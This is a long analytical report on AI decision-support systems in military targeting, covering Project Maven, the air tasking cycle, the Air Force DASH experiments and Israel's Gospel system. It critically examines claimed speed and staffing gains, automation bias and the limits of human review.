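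The group started with drone video. Analysts were spending sixteen-hour days watching it for small signs of a threat, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). Satellite images added to the backlog. In 2022 an executive at the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of its images, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* The group's engineers trained computer-vision models to search this material and alert an analyst to anything of interest. Google helped at first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took its place.

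Finding objects was only part of the problem. Stanley described analysts who still worked from PowerPoint slides and turned between eight disconnected screens. Cukor told an interviewer that staffs used to spend about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Palantir and the other contractors therefore built a shared map and digital forms around the models.

The XVIII Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters that sends forces abroad at short notice, adopted Maven for its artillery. The first trial, in August 2020, did not go especially well, and one soldier said early on that the system didn't work. *Beyond Targeting*, a later CSET study (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), reports that Maven was central to the corps's targeting by 2022. By early 2026, every combatant command, a headquarters that runs US operations in a region or a field such as space, had Maven licences.

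The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery for the US government, develops many of the computer-vision models, called NGA Maven. Palantir's platform, Maven Smart System, displays the models' detections and lets staff act on them. Officials often call either one "Maven", so a claim about accuracy may refer to the NGA's models, while a claim about speed may refer to Palantir's platform.

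### Six functions

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco define an AI decision-support system by six functions, and expect such a system to perform all of them:

1. Ingest: it takes in sensor readings, images, intelligence reports, weather, supply figures and even social media, and connects them in one continuously updated store.
2. Generate: it produces information suited to each user. A fires officer, who coordinates artillery and other strikes, might get a list of likely threats and the units best placed to attack them.
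3. Enable: it lets users build their own displays and change the order of their work.
4. Automate: it carries out routine steps after a decision, such as writing and sending an order in the right format.
5. Share: it gives other authorised users the same information, with the parts they may not see removed.
6. Interface: it exchanges data directly with existing military software, so nobody has to type the data in again.

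Ingesting, generating, enabling and sharing help people to observe and orient. Automating and interfacing help turn a decision into action, the last step of the OODA loop. The list does not include deciding, which a person still does, but faster software now supports the steps before and after the decision.

This puts pressure on the person in the process. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list the risks as less critical thinking, less time spent cross-checking, and demands to cut the time or people allowed for complex judgements. They also argue that speeding up a process rarely helps much unless a headquarters changes who decides, who validates and who oversees.

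### One target through the system

Suppose a satellite photographs an enemy self-propelled gun at the edge of a wood. Combining the accounts by CSIS and the two CSET studies, a staff would deal with it roughly like this:

| Stage | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A vision model finds the gun and draws a yellow box around it | Nothing yet |
| Checking | Shows the image together with other data on the same place | An analyst confirms or rejects the label |
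| Selection | Adds the gun to a shared list of targets | Staff judge whether it is a lawful target and how urgent it is |
| Weapon | Ranks the available weapons by time to strike, distance and, for aircraft, fuel | An officer chooses one |
| Approval | Sends the request up the chain of command | An officer with the authority to do so approves or refuses the strike |
| Order | Passes the target and the fire order to the artillery's own software | The gun or rocket crew fires |
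| Assessment | Stores the reports and images of the result | Analysts judge the damage |

Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* reports that an "AI Asset Tasking Recommender" produces the ranking, and that the screen outlines friendly forces and no-strike zones in blue. The Army and Marine Corps control their guns and rockets with software called the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System. Maven sends it a fire order only "upon human approval", so the strike has a human in the loop.

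Much of the time saved was previously spent collecting data and moving it between systems. Stanley said in March 2026 that staff used to move each detection by hand through eight or nine systems. Retyping was also dangerous, because one wrong digit in a grid reference can move a strike by a kilometre or more. Direct transfer prevents retyping errors, but it does not correct a position that was entered wrongly at the start.

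The analyst's check, the judgement about lawfulness and the final approval are harder to shorten. By Cukor's rough figures, software that removed all of the data gathering would make the work about 33 times as fast ($1/0.03$), even if analysts worked no faster. Any further gain would require people to spend less time on analysis or the machine to do some of it.

Official figures for the time saved are hard to interpret. Stanley told Congress that Maven and a related data platform had cut targeting "from days into seconds". Later in the same statement, he said the time to synchronise targeting in the Middle East had fallen "from weeks to hours". The two figures may describe different parts of the process, but he didn't define either. C4ISRNET reported that John Cogbill, a general in the XVIII Airborne Corps, said a "target pass" now takes less than a minute. In the corps's exercises, a target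 pass means handing a target digitally to the unit that will fire, which can take seconds even if judging whether the strike is lawful took an hour.

In May 2025 the NGA's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, also reported substantially shorter targeting times in exercises, according to Breaking Defense's *AI 'unchained'* (2025). CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". This could be true if all the time saved is in data gathering, but CSIS offers no measurements of either.

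### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The best-known claim about Maven is that 20 people using the software did work that took 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It appears to come from Probasco's 2024 study. She wrote that the XVIII Airborne Corps, with "roughly 20 people in its targeting cell", had matched the performance of the 2003 "time-critical targeting cell", which handled urgent targets and "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members".

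The figure of 20 counts the people in the cell, while the figure of 2,000 counts staff who supported a cell, perhaps including intelligence analysts and planners in other buildings. Probasco doesn't explain how either group was counted, or whether matching the cell's "performance" meant matching its number of targets, speed or accuracy. She based the study on interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors, and on watching one development exercise in June 2023.

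Later accounts dropped the qualification. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco wrote in 2026 that the work "had required 2,000 personnel", and Tom's Hardware mentioned a "2,000-person cell". The accounts also differ on the date, with the 2026 study putting the achievement in 2022 and CSIS linking it to exercises in 2023 and 2024. They all rest on the 2024 study or repeat the same claim, so they don't confirm it independently.

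The figure of 20 also excludes some people. At least 21 companies helped develop the system, and Palantir engineers worked beside the soldiers during exercises and on deployments abroad. NGA staff train the vision models. A fair comparison would also count the people the 2022 cell "benefitted" from.

Cukor's percentages are another reason for caution about the claimed reduction from 2,000 people to 20. If gathering data was 97% of the work, removing all of it would still leave work for 60 people. To get down to 20, the machine would also have to do two-thirds of the remaining analysis, or people would have to do less of it. His figures were offhand, so this doesn't disprove the claim, but it suggests that removing the data gathering alone can't explain the whole reduction.

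Scarlet Dragon, the corps's exercise series, begins with simulations and ends with units firing live rounds at practice targets, with no civilians living nearby. The staff in 2003 was fighting a war against an enemy who hid and moved among civilians, and it had to keep working day and night for weeks, which required several shifts. Aside from Maven, the corps in 2022 also had better satellites and networks than its predecessors.

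The reduction may still be large. A staff that no longer copies data between eight systems needs fewer people, and the corps kept using the software after a poor start. To find out how much of the gain comes from Maven, the Army could run the same exercise with two similar staffs and give only one of them the system. It should record wrong and missed targets as well as the time taken.

### A thousand recommendations an hour

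Probasco reported in 2024 that Army leaders wanted firing units to make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, including decisions to dismiss targets as well as choose them. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* quoted CSET as calling this the "ultimate goal". By March 2026, Whitworth was saying that Maven could generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, according to Tom's Hardware, which took the remark from another news site.

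Software can recommend targets as fast as its computers allow, but each recommendation still needs a decision. One officer approving 1,000 an hour would have 3.6 seconds for each. If a cell of 20 people divided the work and did nothing else, each person would have 72 seconds per target.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of the recommendations are wrong and that a 72-second check catches half of the errors. The cell would miss 25 wrong targets an hour. If the same people spent five minutes on each target and caught nine errors in ten, they would check only 240 targets an hour but miss only about one wrong one. The headquarters would need 84 people to spend five minutes on each of the 1,000 targets, which would remove much of the saving in staff.

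US forces have not needed anything like this rate. In the 2026 war against Iran they struck 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 14 an hour. A long list of candidates could still help a staff choose the 14 that matter most, but that depends on how well the software ranks them, which the rate of 1,000 an hour doesn't measure.

### How accurate are the models?

NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* says the agency has improved its models to "meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance". It gives no figures for this claim and doesn't describe the images or the people in the comparison.

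Those details matter because an average can hide the conditions in which a model fails. For example, a model might find 95% of vehicles in clear weather and 60% in bad weather. If nine in ten test images are clear, it finds 91.5% overall, more than an analyst who finds 90% in any weather. In a winter campaign with bad weather half the time, it finds 77.5%, less than the analyst. A detection rate also doesn't measure false positives, such as a box drawn around a school bus.

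Probasco reports that soldiers noticed an algorithm getting worse as weather conditions changed and worked with the developers to improve it. In some cases operators switched off algorithms that had lost accuracy. This is encouraging, but these soldiers had used Maven through repeated exercises with its engineers in the room, and a new user has neither advantage.

Maven's developers tried a new version in an exercise every 90 days or so, and a contractor, MORSE Corporation, tested the models continuously. The Pentagon's inspector general praised the project in 2022, but for its contract management. Stanley told a conference that his office was testing its algorithms diligently, according to Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI*. His office also runs Maven and promotes it to Congress, so outside testing with published results would carry more weight. Even DOT&E's short reports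 on the F-35 and CEC revealed instability and failures that the manufacturers' accounts left out.

### A platform for everybody

In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a program of record, with formal approval and its own place in the budget, by the end of the fiscal year on 30 September. In a memo quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026), he wrote that the order would give Maven "stable funding". The order also moved oversight of Maven to Stanley's office. NGA's share of Maven was already a program of record by November 2024, according to ExecutiveGov (2024).

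Whitworth counted 20,000 active Maven users in May 2025. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said in September 2026 that the number had risen from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). This growth suggests that staffs find the system more convenient than what they had before, but it is not evidence of good targeting, and some users may only log in to read a report.

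On 1 October the Marine Corps extended Maven access to all its commands, including the reserves (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Its earlier licence had covered only certain units and a single secret-level network. About 5,500 Marines had used Maven in the month before an August training summit. The service had also replaced its manual situation reports with a Maven application. The Army planned to teach the system at its staff college (U.S. Army, *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system*).

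Training matters because such a rapid expansion may bring in many people who know only a little about AI, the group most prone to automation bias in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment.

Headquarters now also use Maven for supplies, readiness and budgets. Stanley said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026). As with CEC, everyone then sees the same picture, including any mistakes in it, and there may no longer be a second system that people can use to catch a wrong entry.

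Faster targeting also creates new bottlenecks. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that artillery units receiving targets from Maven will quickly run out of ammunition. Units report their stocks in messages with a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate, and planners arrange deliveries by voice, email and chat. Maven already holds the list of planned targets, so it could forecast what each unit will fire, compare that with the unit's stocks and keep a draft ammunition order ready for a commander to approve. CSET proposes this extension and a similar tool for planning air operations. It thinks the main obstacle is getting data that units keep in their own spreadsheets.

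### Language models and agents

With the large language models Palantir has added to Maven, users can question documents and data in ordinary English and build their own assistants. Anthropic's Claude was the first such model in the system, but the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic by October 2026, DefenseScoop reported. An unnamed NGA official quoted in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* said that language models make targeting five times as fast, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. CSIS repeats these figures without explaining how they were measured.

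Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer of Maven at NGA, told Manson that the new models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intent and develop courses of action. Analysts can't check a paragraph about an enemy commander's intent against a picture, as they can with the old models' yellow boxes, so it is one of Pfaff's "mysteries", and it may read just as fluently when it is wrong.

The Pentagon wants to go further with agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a series of steps without a new instruction for each. Its AI strategy of January 2026 announced an "Agent Network" for decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", according to Washington Technology's *Startup debuts agentic AI assistant for war* (2026). Palantir and a smaller company, Lumbra, are extending their existing software for it. The Department of War, as the Pentagon is now called,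 says in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* that the agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options "within seconds". It stresses that the network does not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders stay in charge of every decision.

An option proposed by an agent contains many smaller judgements, which might include what the object is, where it is, whether it is still there, which weapon suits it and who else is nearby. If the agent gets each of these five right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, the whole option is right only 77% of the time ($0.95^5$). A commander who wants to verify the option has to check all five judgements, which takes far longer than the few seconds the agent needed.

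Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* quotes a more basic objection from Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, or fragment of text, it produces, so Sikka argues that it will make things up when a task needs more computation than its tokens provide. This is a good reason not to ask a model for a complicated plan in one short answer. The objection applies less to an agent that can write out intermediate steps or pass a calculation to ordinary software.

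Supervision may be the harder problem. Stanley told Congress that the department had deployed over 60,000 agents through GenAI.mil, its general AI portal. A defence intelligence security official outside the Agent Network programme told Defense One that tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge, and the outlet reported that governing all of them will be nearly impossible. Most of these agents presumably do office work, but if one summarises the reports that another uses to propose a target, a mistake could pass through several programs before anyone sees it. The department promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" for Agent Network but does not name an independent tester.

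Some intelligence already reaches its readers without a human check. In June 2025 Whitworth said that NGA was routinely issuing products that "no human hands" had helped to make or send out, Breaking Defense reported. Each one carries a standard label so that the president, the defence secretary and commanders know what they are reading, according to ExecutiveGov. A month earlier, Whitworth had acknowledged that a threat predicted by a model needs some corroboration before anyone briefs a commander or the president on it (ExecutiveGov, 2025). The two positions are compatible if the unchecked products are routine, such as a count of aircraft on a runway.

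The label is useful because it keeps readers from assuming that an analyst has looked at the image. It would be more useful with an estimate of how often such products are wrong. If a headquarters adds one directly to its target list, the officer who approves the strike may be the first person able to notice a mistake, and may see only the summary.

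## Planning air operations: the 72-hour cycle and the DASH experiments

An artillery unit that receives a target from Maven may be able to fire within minutes, but a planned air strike usually takes about three days to prepare. Planners must find a suitable weapon, an aircraft that can carry it, a crew qualified to use it, a tanker to refuel the aircraft and often an escort or a jamming aircraft. Each aircraft needs a time, a call sign and radio frequencies. A headquarters called an air operations center does this for hundreds of targets at a time. Its main product is the air tasking order, which sets out every mission for a 24-hour period.

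Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco chose this process, the joint air tasking cycle, as a case study of what software like Maven might do next. The 72-hour timeline dates from the Vietnam War, and a 2024 Air Force manual still uses it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, one of the two researchers saw how much it frustrated General Tommy Franks, the US commander, who had to wait three or four days to hit about two dozen known targets that had suddenly become urgent.

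### Three days, stage by stage

CSET's study sets out the cycle as follows. The hours count down to the start of the day on which the aircraft fly.

| Stage | Hours before execution | Duration | What the staff do | Main product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives and guidance | 72 to 60 | 12 hours | Turn the commander's aims into directions for the air force | Air operations directive |
| Target development | 60 to 36 | 24 hours | Research, nominate and rank targets | Prioritised target list |
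| Weaponeering and allocation | 48 to 18 | 30 hours | Choose weapons for each target, then assign and schedule aircraft, crews and tankers | Master air attack plan, due about 24 hours before execution |
| Writing the order | 18 to 12 | 6 hours | Add call signs, frequencies, refuelling times and airspace rules | Air tasking order and two supporting documents |
| Execution | 0 | 24 hours | Fly the missions and adapt to events | The strikes themselves |
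| Assessment | During and after execution | Continuous | Judge the results | Damage reports for later target lists |

Units receive the order 12 hours before execution begins, and presumably use the time to load weapons, plan routes and brief crews. Each order covers a full day of flying, so an aircraft may reach its target 72 to 96 hours after the commander's guidance. A new order takes effect every day, so while crews fly one, the staff are preparing the next three.

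Dynamic targeting is quicker, but staffs keep only a few aircraft on alert for it. Franks had too many targets for the alert aircraft, and it was too late to add them to the next day's order because the staff lock the target list 36 hours before execution.

### What software could do

Much of target development takes place in Excel and PowerPoint, and different headquarters hold different copies of the files. If one headquarters moves a building to the no-strike list and another keeps working from an old target list, an aircraft may bomb the building. CSET thinks a single shared database would save time and prevent such errors.

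CSET is more cautious about weaponeering, which means choosing the type and number of weapons for a target. The choice depends partly on what the commander wants to achieve. Planners might use one weapon to close a building for a few days and a different one to destroy its contents. They also have to consider air defences and the risk to civilians. CSET expects software to collect the information planners need, but doubts that it could reliably do this planning.

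CSET considers allocation more promising and compares it to delivery scheduling at FedEx, UPS and Amazon, with weapons as the parcels, air bases as the warehouses and targets as the addresses. If an urgent target comes up, a program can quickly work out which aircraft to move and how that affects every other mission. The comparison has limits because aircraft, unlike delivery vans, may be shot at, and one mission may have to destroy a radar before another can safely pass.

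A scheduling program also needs a score for how much each target matters. In an invented example, the one remaining aircraft could attack either a bridge worth 10 points, with a 50% chance of success, or a depot worth 6 points, with a 90% chance. The expected values are 5.0 and 5.4, so the program chooses the depot. If the staff had given the bridge 11 points, its expected value would have been 5.5 and the program would have chosen the bridge. The scores therefore contain much of the commander's judgement, but a commander may approve the finished plan without having seen them.

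CSET thinks writing the order could become almost automatic. The Air Force's planning system already generates the documents, but people still have to work out many of the details in them. Software could work out those details and also prepare versions that leave out whatever a particular ally isn't allowed to see.

CSET acknowledges that its proposed solutions do not exist, although some of the individual capabilities may be in development. The Air Force has newer planning software, including a cloud-based suite called KRADOS at some of its centers, but CSET found no tool that manages the whole cycle.

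### Why data are the main obstacle

In CSET's example, a target requires four long-range missiles. The software finds a squadron with two pilots and two F-35s that can carry two missiles each, but it can't assign the mission without data on whether both pilots are currently qualified to use that missile. The squadron has this information, but the air operations center has to call and ask for it. The same is true of much of the data on weapon stocks, fuel and aircraft under repair.

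FedEx can schedule deliveries by computer because it has current records of its vehicles, warehouses and staff. The Pentagon recognised 20 years ago that it needed to share data better. CSET reports good progress with intelligence and the positions of friendly units, but little with routine records like FedEx's. Units worry that others will misread their data or find mistakes in it. CSET considers these concerns reasonable but wants the units to help design the system instead of withholding the data. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the services to publish catalogues of their data and make them accessible.

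A telephone call also lets a squadron officer mention news that a database might miss, such as a pilot's illness or a fault that an aircraft has just developed. If planners stop calling, the central records have to be at least as current as what that officer knows.

### How much time would it save?

Writing the order is probably the easiest stage to automate, but it takes only six of the 72 hours. Cutting it to one hour saves at most five hours, or about 7% of the cycle. More generally, if one step takes up a fraction $f$ of the total time $T$, and software makes it $k$ times as fast, the new total is

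$$T' = T\left(1-f+\frac{f}{k}\right)$$

With $T=72$, $f=6/72$ and $k=6$, this gives 67 hours. If the software wrote the order instantly, the cycle would still take 66.

Even those five hours would not automatically bring a strike forward, because each day's order takes effect at a fixed time. The staff could issue the order 17 hours before execution instead of 12, to give crews more time to prepare, or start the whole cycle five hours later, with more recent guidance. A target would move to an earlier day's order only if it would otherwise have missed that order's deadline by less than five hours.

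The stages also overlap, so speeding one up saves time only if later stages are waiting for it. Weaponeering starts 48 hours before execution, but the target list is not final until 36 hours before. If software halved the time needed for target development, the list would be ready when weaponeering starts. Weaponeers who had spent those 12 hours mostly waiting for the final list could then finish up to 12 hours sooner. If they had been fully occupied with targets that were already certain, they would finish no earlier than before. They also can't easily start earlier, because they are working on the previous day's plan until 42 hours before execution.

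CSET writes that software could accelerate steps that take 60 of the 72 hours. That figure is the sum of stages lasting 24, 30 and 6 hours, but it counts a 12-hour overlap twice. The stages actually take 48 hours, from 60 to 12 hours before execution. If software completed them instantly, 24 hours would remain, with 12 hours for guidance and 12 between the order and the start of flying.

CSET's largest specific suggested saving is in allocation, which might take a few hours, including review, instead of 12 to 18. The 12-to-18-hour figure comes from a 2005 study by three Air Force officers, but CSET found that the process has changed little since. If allocation fell from 15 hours to 3 and writing the order from 6 to 1, the staff would save up to 17 hours, or 24% of the 72-hour cycle. The order has to wait for the allocation, so time saved here is more likely to shorten the cycle than time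 saved in target development.

Software might help more by allowing late changes than by shortening the cycle for every target. Franks needed only to replace some targets in the orders for the next day or two with more urgent ones, but this was impractical, mainly because each change affected so many other missions.

### The DASH experiments

The Air Force has tested tools for related decisions in a series of two-week experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The participants are mainly air battle managers, who direct aircraft during an operation and usually have minutes to make a plan. The experiments therefore provide little direct evidence about the 72-hour cycle, although planners in that cycle also choose weapons and assign supporting aircraft.

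Each round tests part of what the Air Force calls its Transformational Model, which divides battle management into separate decisions. Software developers and military crews work in the same building in Las Vegas, so the developers can watch the crews and change the tools as they go. The published results are these:

| Round | Task | Speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, mid-2025 | Decide which actions against an object are permissible, possible and desirable | Seven times as fast with the tools | No more mistakes than people alone |
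| DASH 2, July 2025 | Choose the best available weapon system for a target | 10 options in about 8 seconds by machine; 3 in about 16 minutes by people | Accuracy "on par" with people |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Build a complete course of action | Under a minute by machine; about 19 minutes by people | 97% workable for the best tool; 48% for people |
| MASH, May 2026 | Do all three tasks in sequence | Five or six taskings in the time of one, by one captain's account | No figure published |

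In DASH 1, four industry teams and a military coding team worked with American and Canadian battle managers, according to ExecutiveGov. The Air Force claims the tools made a staff's decisions seven times as fast, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*.

In DASH 2, six industry teams and a military team first watched crews work without help, then built and tested their tools. The final demonstrations compared people working with and without the tools. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. It also describes a case in which only 70% of a tool's recommendations were valid, but one change to the algorithm would have raised this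 to over 90%.

Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 per problem. At one minute each, a person would need five hours to check the options for one problem. The tools also ranked their recommendations (Collins, 2026, *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management*), so a crew might look only at the top few. How often those few are right would then matter much more than how many options there are, but the Air Force has not published that rate.

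Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team that runs the experiments, was more cautious. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), he said that not all the machine's plans were workable and that the errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. He blamed the two-week development time and expected later tools to do better. A hurried crew with some automation bias would be likely to miss such errors.

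In DASH 3, seven development teams worked with American, Canadian and British operators. The tasks ranged from familiar ones, such as planning an air strike or finding new bases for aircraft whose own had been attacked, to unfamiliar ones, such as protecting a disabled ship or investigating a strange radio signal. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), the Air Force's official account, gives the figures of 97% and 48% for plans that were "viable and tactically valid". It quotes one operator, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who said that some of the machine's plans were "about 80% solutions" and a good place to start.

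MASH, the next experiment, connected tools from different companies, so that one program's output became the next one's input. Six industry teams and a military team took part, and members of the Space Force joined the crews for the first time. Captain Adam Sochia said that his team had needed up to an hour for one tasking a week earlier, but could do five or six in the same time with the tool (Henley, 2026, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*). Some of the improvement may have come from a week's practice. Connecting the tools creates a new risk, because if the first program's output omits a possible action, the later programs never receive it.

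A Space Force officer led the crew in the latest round, in July 2026. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* mentions data on the operators' workload but no results for speed or accuracy. The official account, which Air Force Reserve Command published in September, presents the round as confirmation that commanders face the same basic problems in every domain, from land to space, but a two-week event is limited evidence for such a broad claim.

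### What the DASH results are worth

The reported gains in speed vary widely. Breaking Defense compared the time per option in DASH 2 and found the machine about 400 times as fast. The times for the whole set of options, 8 seconds against 16 minutes, make it 120 times as fast. According to Collins, Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, said 16 times. The DASH 3 figures are also slightly inconsistent. Ohlund said "up to 90%", but going from 19 minutes to under one is a cut of about 95%.

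Most of these figures appear to cover how long the software takes to produce an option and leave out the time a person needs to check it. If a crew in DASH 2 had spent two minutes reviewing the machine's ten options, they would have finished in 2 minutes and 8 seconds, or 7.5 times as fast as people alone. This is close to the seven-fold gain in DASH 1 and to Sochia's five or six taskings, which both describe people using the tools. The tasks differed, so the similarity may be a coincidence, but a roughly seven-fold gain is more believable for a whole crew than a 400-fold one.

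The DASH 3 quality figures also compare machines with people working without them. They therefore show neither augmentation nor synergy, the two kinds of benefit that Ciancarini and Pareschi distinguish. To assess human-machine teaming, an experiment would need to measure the share of plans that were workable after a crew had reviewed and corrected the machine's suggestions. That share could be higher than 97%, or lower if the crew made good plans worse.

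The comparison also favours the machines because the 97% is the best tool's score, while the 48% describes the people's plans in general. If seven equally good tools each produced a workable plan 80% of the time, and evaluators scored 20 plans from each, the highest score would average about 91% by luck alone. Luck can't explain the whole gap between 97% and 48%, but a fair comparison would use the average for all the tools or test the winning tool again on new problems.

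The people in DASH 3 also worked at a disadvantage. Ohlund told Breaking Defense, in *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), that the organisers had deliberately taken them outside their normal training, put them under stress and given them an hour. Most were used to Air Force operations in the air, and one had only two years' training. People and machines received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but the people tended to forget or misremember its figures on missiles and jammers. The company that made the best tool had prepared the data and spreadsheets in advance so that its software could read them. CSET's concern about data applies here too, because a headquarters at war would not give a company everything its software needs, neatly organised.

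The result is still meaningful. In war, too, inexperienced staff face unfamiliar problems under pressure, and a tool that keeps track of every figure would be very useful to them. But the result doesn't measure the gap between software and experienced staff using their own systems.

The scenarios were simpler than real operations in some respects. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so the organisers introduced effects such as closed airfields by hand. This gap is notable because Claude's example of a subtle error in DASH 2 involved the weather. The experiments also used unclassified approximations of real weapons data, because getting new software approved for secret networks can take months. Ohlund said his team had seen no hallucinations (invented or irrelevant output), but a plan without them can still be bad.

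The Air Force organised the experiments, judged the plans and published the results. In its public accounts, it does not state how many people it tested, how many plans it scored or whether the judges knew which plans came from a machine. A DefenseScoop reporter watched part of DASH 2, which does not amount to an independent analysis. The Air Force Research Laboratory collected data on performance, workload and teamwork, but no detailed technical report appears to be public. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the analysis of MASH was still under way.

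Ohlund said that none of the tools in DASH 3 was ready for planning staffs to use, and that generating courses of action was only one of 13 steps towards a plan that crews can carry out. As in the 72-hour cycle, the tools' effect on the whole process depends on how long the other steps take and whether they have to wait for this one.

### Does a faster cycle make a better force?

Lieutenant General Clinton Hinote, then the Air Force's deputy chief of staff for strategy, raised doubts about this in 2020. He had seen the Army's Project Convergence, an experiment in which computers recognised targets, exchanged data and ranked possible actions. It impressed him, and he thought automation could make such work about ten times as fast. The Army argued that the extra speed would give commanders more time in a complicated battle, but Hinote wondered whether it would, and whether they would use the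 time well (National Academies, *Adapting to Shorter Time Cycles in the United States Air Force*, 2021).

Hinote also warned that assuming faster is always better can be dangerous, and that speed might not be the best way for the United States to defeat China. He pointed out that Boyd's OODA loop includes feedback, so a force might do well to give up some speed to learn from what it has just done. He thought the future art of command might lie in knowing when to move quickly and when to move slowly.

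This could apply to air strikes. Suppose aircraft attack 100 targets and destroy 70, but analysts need a day to establish which ones. A staff that waits can send 30 missions against the remaining targets. A staff that plans the next attack immediately has to either send 100 missions, 70 of them against targets already destroyed, or leave the remaining 30 alone. Faster planning helps the second staff only if the damage reports also arrive sooner.

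Speed matters most when the target can move. Suppose a mobile missile launcher stays in one place for 24 hours on average and is equally likely to leave at any moment. The probability that it is still there after $t$ hours is $e^{-t/24}$, which is 5% after 72 hours, 37% after 24 hours and 96% after one hour. Cutting five hours from the 72 raises the probability only from 5% to 6%, so a slightly faster planning cycle would be of little use against such a launcher. The staff would need dynamic targeting, with more aircraft on alert. A fixed target such as a bridge will still be there after 72 hours, but striking it may be less useful by then if the army that was going to cross it has moved.

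Richard Hallion, a senior adviser at the Science and Technology Policy Institute, suggested at the workshop that speed matters most at the lowest tactical level, where getting a weapon to its target quickly may give senior decision-makers more time to think. Doug DeMaio, a retired Air Force colonel, argued that machines could help most with observing and orienting, and pointed out that knowing something does not oblige a commander to act on it. He also thought forces could move faster if they shared ideas, terms and plans, which requires training as well as software.

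Hinote expected growing autonomy to become normal, with a shift from humans in the loop to humans on the loop where the machine was very likely to hit the right target. But he pointed out that if algorithms rank a commander's options, they will contain the commander's intent, as the scores for the bridge and the depot do. Commanders might therefore have to spend much of their time in peacetime training their own algorithms instead of building relationships with other countries, as they do now. Any estimate of how much time the software saves should include the time spent on this training.

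The DASH experiments have not settled Hinote's question about what people do with the time they gain. Ohlund wants commanders to have more options and to carry out several attacks at once, while Dennis Williams, a Canadian captain who took part in DASH 3, hoped the tools would free up time for "the human aspects of warfare". A crew could use the same 18 minutes for either. The Air Force could find out which they do by recording how long crews examine each plan, how many bad plans they reject, and whether they keep examining and rejecting plans this way when their superiors expect more plans an hour.

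## Machine-recommended targets in Gaza and Iran

In two recent wars, software reportedly helped armed forces present many more targets to the people who approve strikes. Israel began bombing Gaza on 7 October 2023, after Palestinian armed groups led by Hamas attacked southern Israel. The United States attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, in Operation Epic Fury. Officials of both countries say that people decided what to strike. The dispute is over how much those people checked the targets first, and much of the evidence comes from officers who spoke anonymously.

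### Gospel and the supply of targets

Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, recommends buildings and other structures to attack. Nobody disputes that it exists. On 2 November 2023 the Israeli military's spokesperson said the military used automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace", according to *‘A mass assassination factory’*, an investigation by Israel's +972 Magazine and its sister site, Local Call.

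Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, had already told a newspaper that the military had at times produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, while its new "machine" produced 100 a day during an 11-day operation in 2021. But Kochavi was describing a targets division with hundreds of officers and soldiers as well as AI. Like the claim that 20 people with Maven replaced 2,000, his comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the software.

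The rate of strikes rose too. The military said it had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, about 429 a day. The magazine's figures for four earlier operations in Gaza give averages of roughly 100 to 190 targets a day. Intelligence officers who had served in two of them said that at such rates the air force had run out of targets of military value within three weeks. If they are right, a faster supply of targets removed a limit on how long Israel could keep bombing.

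What the military struck also depended on what commanders counted as a target. Software can find buildings with some link to Hamas, but people decided how strong a link justified a strike. On 11 October the military's spokesperson said 1,329 of the first 2,687 targets were "power targets", a category that includes tower blocks and public buildings. Anonymous officers said the military hit these to make civilians put pressure on Hamas. The air force's chief of staff said every attack had a legitimate military target.

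A former intelligence officer told the magazine that a person looked at each of Gospel's targets before an attack but "need not spend a lot of time on them". Someone who had worked in the targets division described following a checklist and being judged by the number of targets produced. Neither said exactly how long a check took.

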